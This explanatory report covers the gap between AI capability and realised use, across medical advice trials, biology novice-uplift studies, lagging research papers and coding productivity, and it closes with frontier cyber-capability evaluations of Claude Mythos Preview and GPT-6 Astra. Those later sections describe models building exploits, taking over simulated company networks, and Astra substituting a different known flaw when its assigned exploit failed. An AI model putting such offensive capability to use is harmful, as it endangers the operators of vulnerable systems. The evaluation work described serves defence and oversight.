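- The other described the same symptoms but said the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever. GPT-4o told this user to go to the emergency room.

Andrew Bean, the lead author, takes this as a case of very small words making big differences, but the two users also gave different facts. Only the second mentioned the sudden onset, a major warning sign of bleeding on the brain. A good doctor would have asked the first user how the headache began. The first user's message also gave enough cause for concern, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light are well-known signs of meningitis. GPT-4o mentioned meningitis only to the second user.

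The researchers studied only about 30 chats in detail, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), so these examples show how the losses happen but are weak evidence of how common each kind is.

### What the 94.9% measures

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that it is somewhat misleading to say the models did better "alone", because people with expertise probably wrote the queries. Her objection is fair, because doctors had already gathered and summarised the relevant facts, which is a large part of making a diagnosis. Still, the participants had the same facts, so the trial shows that people with full information often fail to pass it on. Real patients have no such summary, though they know their own symptoms better than a participant knows an invented patient's.

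The models had much less hidden ability to draw out when choosing the next step. They were right 56.3% of the time with the full scenario, so perfect communication might have added about 13 points. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of advice, cites a more recent study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. The study used prepared cases, so patients forgetting to mention something can't explain that result.

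The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024. OpenAI told the New York Times that it has retired its model from the trial, and that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking more questions will help only if the model asks the right ones. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) examines 943 consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to reach the correct diagnosis over several exchanges. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. In another 40%, it had enough information but hedged or gave general advice about tests. The three models made nearly the same mix of errors, though none is among today's strongest.

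Most medical benchmarks can't detect these failures because they supply all the facts at the start. In 26 of 30 comparisons in the Oxford study, the model's score on multiple-choice exam questions was higher than the score of participants using it. In some, the model scored above 80% and its users below 20%. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) therefore proposes testing how well models question the user, with cases that open with an incomplete, misspelled message and reveal the danger only in later turns.

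### Doctors with a model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that doctors got surprisingly little benefit from GPT-4. Doctors ought to get more from a model than the public does, because they know which facts matter and can judge a suggested diagnosis. In the study, 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. All of them could use their normal resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 can't have learned the answers in training. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

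Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it (95% confidence interval for the difference, −4 to 8 percentage points). GPT-4 alone scored 92% over three runs through the six cases, using a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. By contrast, 14 of the 50 doctors had used such a chatbot never or only once.

Poor prompting is therefore a plausible explanation, but doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

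*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring with 70 doctors but changed how they worked with the model. The doctors pasted the entire case into a customised version of GPT-4, so they didn't have to decide what to tell it. In one group, the model gave its opinion first. In the other, the doctors first answered on their own, and the model then set out where it agreed and disagreed with them and commented on both views.

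| Trial | Doctors without a model | Doctors with a model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first (means) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first (means) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The model alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section, and doctors using the model came close to both figures. The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who answered before the model did. Their rise to 82% may be partly due to a second look at the case, which would have helped even without a model. The group that saw the model's opinion first did not get this second look and still scored slightly higher than 82%.

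The redesign also had a side effect. The researchers had told the model to form its own view before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggest it didn't always do so, and a second opinion is less useful if it partly repeats the first.

The evidence on training is thinner. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* reports that general practitioners and internists scored higher when they used AI after a tailored course than they had before the course. The participants were volunteers and the study was not a randomised trial, so the course, access to AI and practice could each explain part of the gain.

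Trials with medical students give mixed results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small pilot with simulated emergencies, teams with a model were neither faster nor more accurate. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with a model chose the wrong answer. The observers suspected that the students wrote poor prompts and trusted the model too much, whereas many users in the Oxford trial trusted it too little.

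### Advice that nobody had to ask for

If the main difficulty is writing a good prompt, a tool that needs no prompt should solve it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested such a tool with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without it. The tool ran inside the clinics' electronic records and generated advice automatically as the officers filled them in.

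Expert reviewers found that officers with the tool kept better records and made more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, against 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, though the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that even a trial with 9,691 patients could have missed a modest benefit.

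The reviewers also examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert. They rated about 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers didn't have to prompt the tool for this advice, but they followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The reviewers considered only 28.4% of the officers' decisions to follow or disregard the advice justified. They didn't think officers who departed from it usually had a good reason, such as something the patient said that isn't in the record.

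### Novices in a laboratory

Governments and AI developers worry that models could help untrained people with dangerous biological work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked without guidance on tasks relevant to that concern. Seventy-seven of them had the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

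Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. With only nine successes, the trial was very unlikely to detect a moderate effect. The researchers therefore added an analysis after the trial that pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Models of that generation most likely gave a small benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

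The participants had four hours of training in how to use the models and sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so they can't have failed for lack of effort with them. The models gave useful instructions for some tasks but often gave wrong answers for others, which is a limit of the models as well as of the users. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are hard to learn from text.

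Models helped far more when the whole task was on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested novices on difficult biology questions and computer-based problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts, who had the internet but no models, on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. Only 57 people took part, and ten of them answered the written and multiple-choice questions, so the 4.16 figure is uncertain.

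The models alone often did even better. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers gave the models each question without worked examples, so skilful prompting can't explain their lead. Novices with hours to work and several models to compare sometimes gave worse answers than they could have got by pasting in the question and accepting the reply.

### Users as elicitors, or as half of the system

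These results may mean that the models have the ability but users are poor at eliciting it. The improvement between the two trials with doctors supports this, because Everett and colleagues mainly changed the instructions and the order of work. In the Oxford trial, though, the models' ability to diagnose a complete written case was not latent, since the researchers had observed it. It is unclear whether the models could also have obtained a complete case by questioning a layperson. A simple test would be to give the models a standing instruction to question the user as a doctor would, and try this with real people.

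Alternatively, the ability seen in use belongs to the person and the model together. The 94.9% then measures a model paired with the doctors who wrote the scenarios, and the 34.5% similar models paired with members of the public. This explanation fits the results from the Kenyan clinics and the laboratory better, because a better prompt can't make an officer act on an alert or give a novice steady hands. Elicitation seems to explain most of the gap when the whole task is text, and less of it when someone has to observe, decide or act.

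The two interpretations imply different estimates of risk. If the model has the ability and users are just bad at eliciting it, a trial with novices understates the danger, because a more skilled person or a better interface could get much more from the same model. If the ability belongs to the user and model together, a high benchmark score overstates what a novice could do with the model. In either case, averages are a poor guide to risk, since a single successful person could do great harm, and a trial with 77 model users is too small to show what the most capable one in ten thousand would achieve.

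The average user matters most for benefits. In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench*, 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and few of them probably wrote like the doctors who prepared the Oxford scenarios. If elicitation is the problem, developers can fix much of it with software that asks the right questions or reads the patient's record. If the ability belongs to the user and model together, developers also have to show that people act sensibly on the answers. This is why Bean and colleagues want trials with real users before deployment, as for new medicines. The Kenyan tool cost about four cents per patient, and the trial's central estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Even a small real benefit would be worth having at that price. It might grow if officers followed more of the sound advice.

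## Published studies and everyday use: how far recognition lags

The Oxford trial of medical advice appeared in February 2026 but used models from 2024. Trials and peer review take time, and developers release better models in the meantime. In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor measured how common this problem is across the academic literature.

The researchers searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work published between January 2022 and April 2026 that mentioned language models or named one, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Of the 112,303 papers they found, 18,574 tested at least one named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. Many of these were in medicine, and the rest covered law, coding, education, science and other subjects. The researchers used a DeepSeek model to read the titles and abstracts, and checked its output against a sample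 of 231 papers that they had coded themselves. They estimate that the search caught about 60% of the relevant papers. If anything, the papers it missed seem to have used slightly older models.

### A common scale for models

To say how far a tested model was from the best one available, Gringras and Salahshoor needed a single scale. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Models rarely take all the same tests, so their average scores can't be compared directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the solution behind the index, which resembles a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

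score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from a large table of results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. METR's time horizons use a similar curve, but Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores instead of human completion times.

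Epoch AI sets the index's arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them. If a model scores 50% on both WeirdML (α = 0.08) and ARC-AGI (α = 0.21), a model 10 points lower should score about 31% on WeirdML and 11% on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, 10 points would be about a fourfold difference in the length of task a model can complete.

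The index can underrate specialised models and overrate models whose developers optimised for particular benchmarks. A forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the index to IQ because modelling assumptions determine the spacing of both scales. A ten-point gain near the top may not represent the same improvement as a ten-point gain near the bottom. This is a bigger problem for claims about how fast a gap is growing than for claims that a gap exists.

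### How far behind the papers are

In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. Papers varied widely, and about 17% tested the leading model. The gap also grew by about 4 points a year, because the best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year while the models in the papers improved by only around 8. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a separate study of medical papers, by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, that also found a growing lag, measured by the age of the models.

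The 10.45 figure is much less certain than the existence of a gap. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of testing. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The result depends heavily on this assumption:

| When testing took place | Papers | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of publication, unless the paper gives a date | 12,671 | 14.84 |
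| 180 days earlier, unless the paper gives a date | 12,668 | 10.45 |
| 365 days earlier, unless the paper gives a date | 12,649 | 3.83 |
| On the stated date, leaving out all other papers | 746 | 3.52 |

The last two rows are close, perhaps because the true delay is often nearer to a year than to six months. Alternatively, researchers who record their dates may also be more careful to choose a strong model. Recomputing the gap for those 746 papers under the 180-day assumption would help distinguish between the two explanations.

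The first row may matter most to someone reading a new paper, because it is the closest to a comparison with the models available on the day of publication. A publishing delay doesn't make the experiment flawed, but the reader still gets old information.

Vague model names also add some error. Many researchers report only that they tested "ChatGPT". In their main analysis, Gringras and Salahshoor treat this as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, which is unlikely to be right for a paper from 2025. When they instead guessed the model from the paper's date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

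### Older models, cheaper versions and unreported settings

The most obvious cause of the gap is the age of the models studied. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was still the most common model in papers published in early 2026.

Some researchers also chose a weaker version when a stronger one from the same family was available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 4,014 papers in which the two versions had come out within 90 days of each other, and the median difference was 12.63 points. This median depends heavily on one release date. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were released exactly 90 days apart in their data. If OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 is used, the gap is 91 days, the pair no longer qualifies, and the median falls to 8.54. The difference also had to be positive, because the analysis included only papers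 where a stronger version existed.

The index gap doesn't account for the settings researchers used, and most papers report little about them. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% stated in the abstract whether it was on, and 21.2% did so in the full text. Only 5.6% of the full texts on models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to any. Just 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied. These omissions matter because settings can change a result completely, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But a researcher who didn't report a setting may still have chosen a good one, so these percentages don't measure how well researchers elicited the models' capabilities.

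To show how such choices could add up, Gringras and Salahshoor start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a software repair benchmark and apply nine downgrades, ending at 9.9%. Six of the steps are estimates from related experiments, and the other three also switch to an older model. The 9.9% is therefore an illustration of what might happen rather than a measured result.

### From one model to "AI"

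An old test does little harm if readers know which model it covers. But about half of the abstracts (52.5%, 95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) contained a conclusion about AI or language models in general, and the odds of an abstract doing so rose by about 23% a year. A study might test GPT-4o mini with no tools and conclude that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor or official who reads only the abstract can't tell that the conclusion comes from one cheap model.

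The worst combination of problems is less common, appearing in 8.9% of papers in medicine, law, education and science. These papers tested a model at least 12 points behind, failed a check on how they elicited its abilities or reported its settings, and drew a general conclusion without comparing the model to people.

Nobody reran the experiments with better models, so this evidence doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong. Some failures may persist, as ChatGPT Health's trouble with emergencies suggests.

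Testing old models doesn't seem to have made the literature more pessimistic either. If it had, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further from the frontier than papers with positive ones. The estimated difference was −0.29 points, with a confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20, so there was no clear sign of this. Perhaps researchers give better models harder tasks, which would keep the share of negative results steady even as the models improve. In that case, readers could learn little about progress from a paper's conclusion without also looking at the task.

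Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals require papers to state the exact model version, the scope of the claim and the reasoning setting, which would take about two sentences. Readers could then judge how old the evidence is, though papers wouldn't appear sooner.

### Experts also underestimated progress

Out-of-date papers would matter less if experts kept up with AI in other ways, but their forecasts suggest that they often don't keep up with benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports survey forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and to reach 33% only by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one edition of the test. The problems change over time, so later scores could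 be lower, but the 2026 forecast was already far too low.

In a post, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar pattern in older forecasts of the best AI scores by June 2025 on three benchmarks: MATH, a set of mathematics problems; MMLU, which covers many academic subjects; and QuALITY, a reading test. Specialists had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, respectively, to the outcomes that occurred. Superforecasters underestimated progress even more.

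None of these three misses is surprising by itself, since events with a 25% chance are common. It is more telling that all three went in the same direction. The chance of all three misses would be about 2% if they were independent, but the same advances in AI raise scores on many tests at once. The misses are therefore better evidence of one shared error than of three separate ones. They also concern test scores, which can rise much faster than a model's usefulness.

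### OpenAI's case for a capability overhang

People who know that a model has a capability may still not use it. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Its main evidence is that heavy ChatGPT users use seven times more "thinking capabilities" than typical users.

This phrase refers to reasoning tokens, which a model produces as it works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI counted them for each monthly user on the $20-a-month Plus plan, so that everyone in the comparison had paid for the same access, and compared the user at the 95th percentile with the median user. Heavy users used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message. Dividing the sevenfold difference in total tokens by three gives about 2.3, so they probably also sent a little over twice as many messages,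 though this is a rough calculation.

The sevenfold figure measures inequality among users, not the gap between how people use the tools and what the tools can do. In almost any service, a user at the 95th percentile consumes more than the median user. The figure doesn't show that the median user has problems that need more reasoning, or would get better results from it. OpenAI admits that the measure is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't capture the upper limit of what the tools can do. It argues that the true overhang is larger, because its own employees use 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus user. But people who build AI have unusual needs, so their usage is a poor guide to what others are missing.

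OpenAI found that leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. As OpenAI acknowledges, a $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be unusually keen users.

Better evidence comes from the features people never try. Among active users whose employers pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Some of them would very likely have found these features useful. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. This is only a correlation, and people whose jobs suit AI would both use it more and gain more from it.

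OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument. The report promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments education schemes, data centres and other partnerships. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that greater use would mainly benefit OpenAI, which the report doesn't address. OpenAI also sells computing power, and its *AI for human agency* equates seven times more thinking power with seven times more computing power.

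The claim also became stronger as people repeated it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the heaviest users used "seven times the amount of intelligence" that the average user did. The report had measured token use, and a model can use many tokens and still give a wrong answer.

### More code, but not much more software

The opposing view is that people use AI less than they could because it is unreliable on parts of their work, or because organisations take time to change. On this view, much of the apparent overhang would remain even if everyone became a heavy user.

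Software development is a good place to test this, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task on their own. The table shows the estimated combined effect of adopting all three kinds.

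| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. These figures are not entirely comparable. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, notes that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents can't release software directly. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases did.

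Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, test it and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero would mean not at all. A simple version of their model for one stage is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

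where X is the amount of code, H is the amount of human review, Y is the finished output, and the exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. The equal weights are invented for this example. If X and H both start at 1, Y is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%, unless people also do more reviewing.

Developers who use coding agents this much would presumably count as heavy users by OpenAI's standard, yet most of the additional code didn't become released software. More use therefore doesn't guarantee a proportional benefit. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise, even though most of the marketplaces had more new apps. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people need time to find them.

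The study has other limitations. Developers chose for themselves whether to adopt the tools, though the researchers found no sign that adopters were speeding up beforehand. Most of the data come from public projects, so they don't cover the software that companies write for internal use, some of which may be valuable even though it is never released.

Unreliable tools and slow reorganisation are hard to separate here. Demirer told Eastwood that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that people have to do because AI isn't good at them. Careful review is also reasonable, since METR found that AI-written repairs that pass automatic tests are often not good enough to accept. The evidence on how much agents help experienced programmers is mixed. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues in which agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, and other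 studies that found gains of 35% to 40%.

### Gains for workers and flat effects on profit

Companies in other industries report a similar pattern. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as the year before.

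The flat 37% is evidence against the idea that wider use quickly produces large gains, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect. The answers come from people's own impressions, and a small effect on profit is hard to detect in a large company. Workers may also spend the time they save on things that don't raise profit.

About a fifth of respondents said the cost of running AI had limited their use of it. For them, low use may be sensible, because a model can have an ability that isn't worth paying for on a given task.

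Business leaders also overestimated how soon AI would change their organisations. In the previous year's survey, the share who expected AI to reduce their workforce was about twice the share who now report that it did. This can be consistent with forecasters having underestimated test scores, because a model can improve quickly while the organisation using it changes slowly.

About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. Their organisations were more likely to have redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. This fits the bottleneck explanation and suggests some of the overhang is real, but individual users can't close it. The survey can't establish that the redesign caused the profits, since well-run companies may be better at both. McKinsey also sells advice on this kind of reorganisation, so its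 conclusion deserves the same caution as OpenAI's.

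## Cyberattack ability: from a laboratory's finding to official recognition

Recognising an ability late may cost a company some profit. The delay is more dangerous when the ability is breaking into computer systems, because criminals could discover it before defenders do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced such an ability in a new model before the public could use that model.

Anthropic made the first announcement on 7 April, when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected technology and security companies. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for such dangers, told Axios that the model had the skills of an advanced security researcher.

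Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports a large improvement over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, but the model's ability to develop exploits led to the restriction. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could find complex vulnerabilities, but that Anthropic worried most about its ability to exploit them. In Anthropic's internal tests, the model turned vulnerabilities into the building blocks of exploits and combined those into complete attacks.

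Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which organisations with access to the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, were to use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The programme later grew into three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

### How AISI checked the claim

When a company calls its own model too dangerous to release, it also advertises the model, and most outsiders had no access to Mythos Preview. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that governments wanted independent verification. In the UK this was the job of AISI, which had early access to the model. AISI had been testing models' cyber abilities since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models.

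AISI first used capture the flag exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each of these tasks tests a single skill, while a real attack chains many steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore also covers "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this.

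Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview kept improving up to that limit, as newer models did in AISI's other cyber tests.

AISI's conclusion was narrower than Anthropic's public warnings. It found that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

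The model also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which AISI had built to measure how well a model could attack the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the network that runs ordinary office systems, so the result gave little information about that ability.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved at a different point in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With only ten runs per checkpoint, the increase from 3 to 6 completions of "The Last Ones" could be due to chance. The first completion of "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger.

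A public dispute over Mythos Preview also arose partly because the two sides were talking about different checkpoints with the same name. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, the same number as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint that AISI tested, and some people argued that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out that some benchmark results came from an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5. The companies in Project Glasswing had a much stronger version from April.

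Some of AISI's tests are also too easy to measure the limits of Mythos Preview's ability. When AISI estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, it caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than that trend predicted. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, so AISI has no failures from which to estimate an upper limit. AISI is now building simulations with active defences.

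The British government gave practical advice as well as running tests. AISI told organisations to install security updates promptly, control who has access to their systems and keep comprehensive logs. This advice follows from the test results, since the networks that Mythos Preview was shown to be able to attack lacked basic protection. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the UK on computer security, published guidance on using AI models to find vulnerabilities.

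### Whether smaller models could find the same flaws

Restricting Mythos Preview would achieve little if cheap models that anyone can download had the same ability. Stanislav Fort, who founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, makes a version of this argument in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He tested small open models on flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, and they recovered much of the same analysis. Fort concludes that the advantage lies in the system that security experts build around a model rather than in the model.

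Many sceptics cited this result, including the security expert Bruce Schneier and the AI critic Gary Marcus. But the forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the small models received a lot of help, such as being told which parts of the code to look at and being given a description of the flaw.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports tests of several models without this help. Semgrep, which sells software for checking code, gave the models the entire file that contained one of the flaws, as Anthropic had done, and none of them found it. When given only the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) with the flaw in it, the models came closer, but they identified the flaw reliably only with a precise description of how it worked.

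Such a description isn't a reasonable prompt in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, because it supplies most of what a bug hunter has to find out. Pointing to the right function reveals less, but it still removes part of the search.

Fort could reply that software can do the searching by showing every function to a small, cheap model. Whether this works depends on how often the model raises false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 10,000 functions and one has a serious flaw. If the model always recognises the flaw but also flags 2% of the sound functions, it will produce one correct warning and about 200 false ones. Someone then has to check them all, unless the system can do so automatically. A good system could therefore make a small model much more dangerous, which supports Fort's general point. But a test in which the model sees only flawed code can't establish how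 much more dangerous it would be.

Both companies have a product to sell. AISLE benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model, and Semgrep benefits if they believe that finding flaws is hard. Still, Semgrep's experiment is closer than AISLE's to the task Mythos Preview performed. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports on AISLE's work and a second replication effort, and notes that neither disputed the model's overall performance.

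The dispute also largely didn't address Anthropic's main concern. Cheng and colleagues were less worried about models recognising a flaw than about the later steps of an attack. For those steps, the gap between open models and the best restricted ones is a better guide. AISI found DeepSeek's open V4-Pro comparable on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. It warned that this didn't show whether open models would soon match the more recent advance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do follow with a similar lag, the restriction is useful but gives defenders only months to repair their software.

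### How a capability threshold works

In its announcement, Anthropic expressed concern about one model. A capability threshold is more general, because a developer states in advance what level of ability will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

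For computer security, a model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

Deciding whether a model meets such a condition takes more than comparing a test score with a threshold, because test results give only a lower bound on ability. Suppose ability lay on a single scale, with the threshold at T. Let L be the lower bound from testing, and U the most the model could plausibly do with much better elicitation. If L is at or above T, the tests have shown that the model has crossed the threshold. If U is below T, the developer can rule this out. If L is below T but U isn't, the tests haven't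 shown that the model has crossed the threshold, but the developer can't rule it out.

Evaluators can't measure U directly, so they have to infer it from how hard they tried and whether trying harder still helped. A weak test therefore can't justify concluding that a model is safe, however low the score, though it can justify concluding that the model is unsafe if the model succeeds.

### OpenAI's statements about Astra

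OpenAI first placed GPT-6 Astra, the model whose puzzle scores depended heavily on the harness, in the middle case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical. The company had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that the model might meet the threshold.

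On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first model to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives several kinds of evidence, including a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs programs. The score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the flaws were public and Astra may have learned about some of them in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

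OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. These results are much harder to explain by memorisation.

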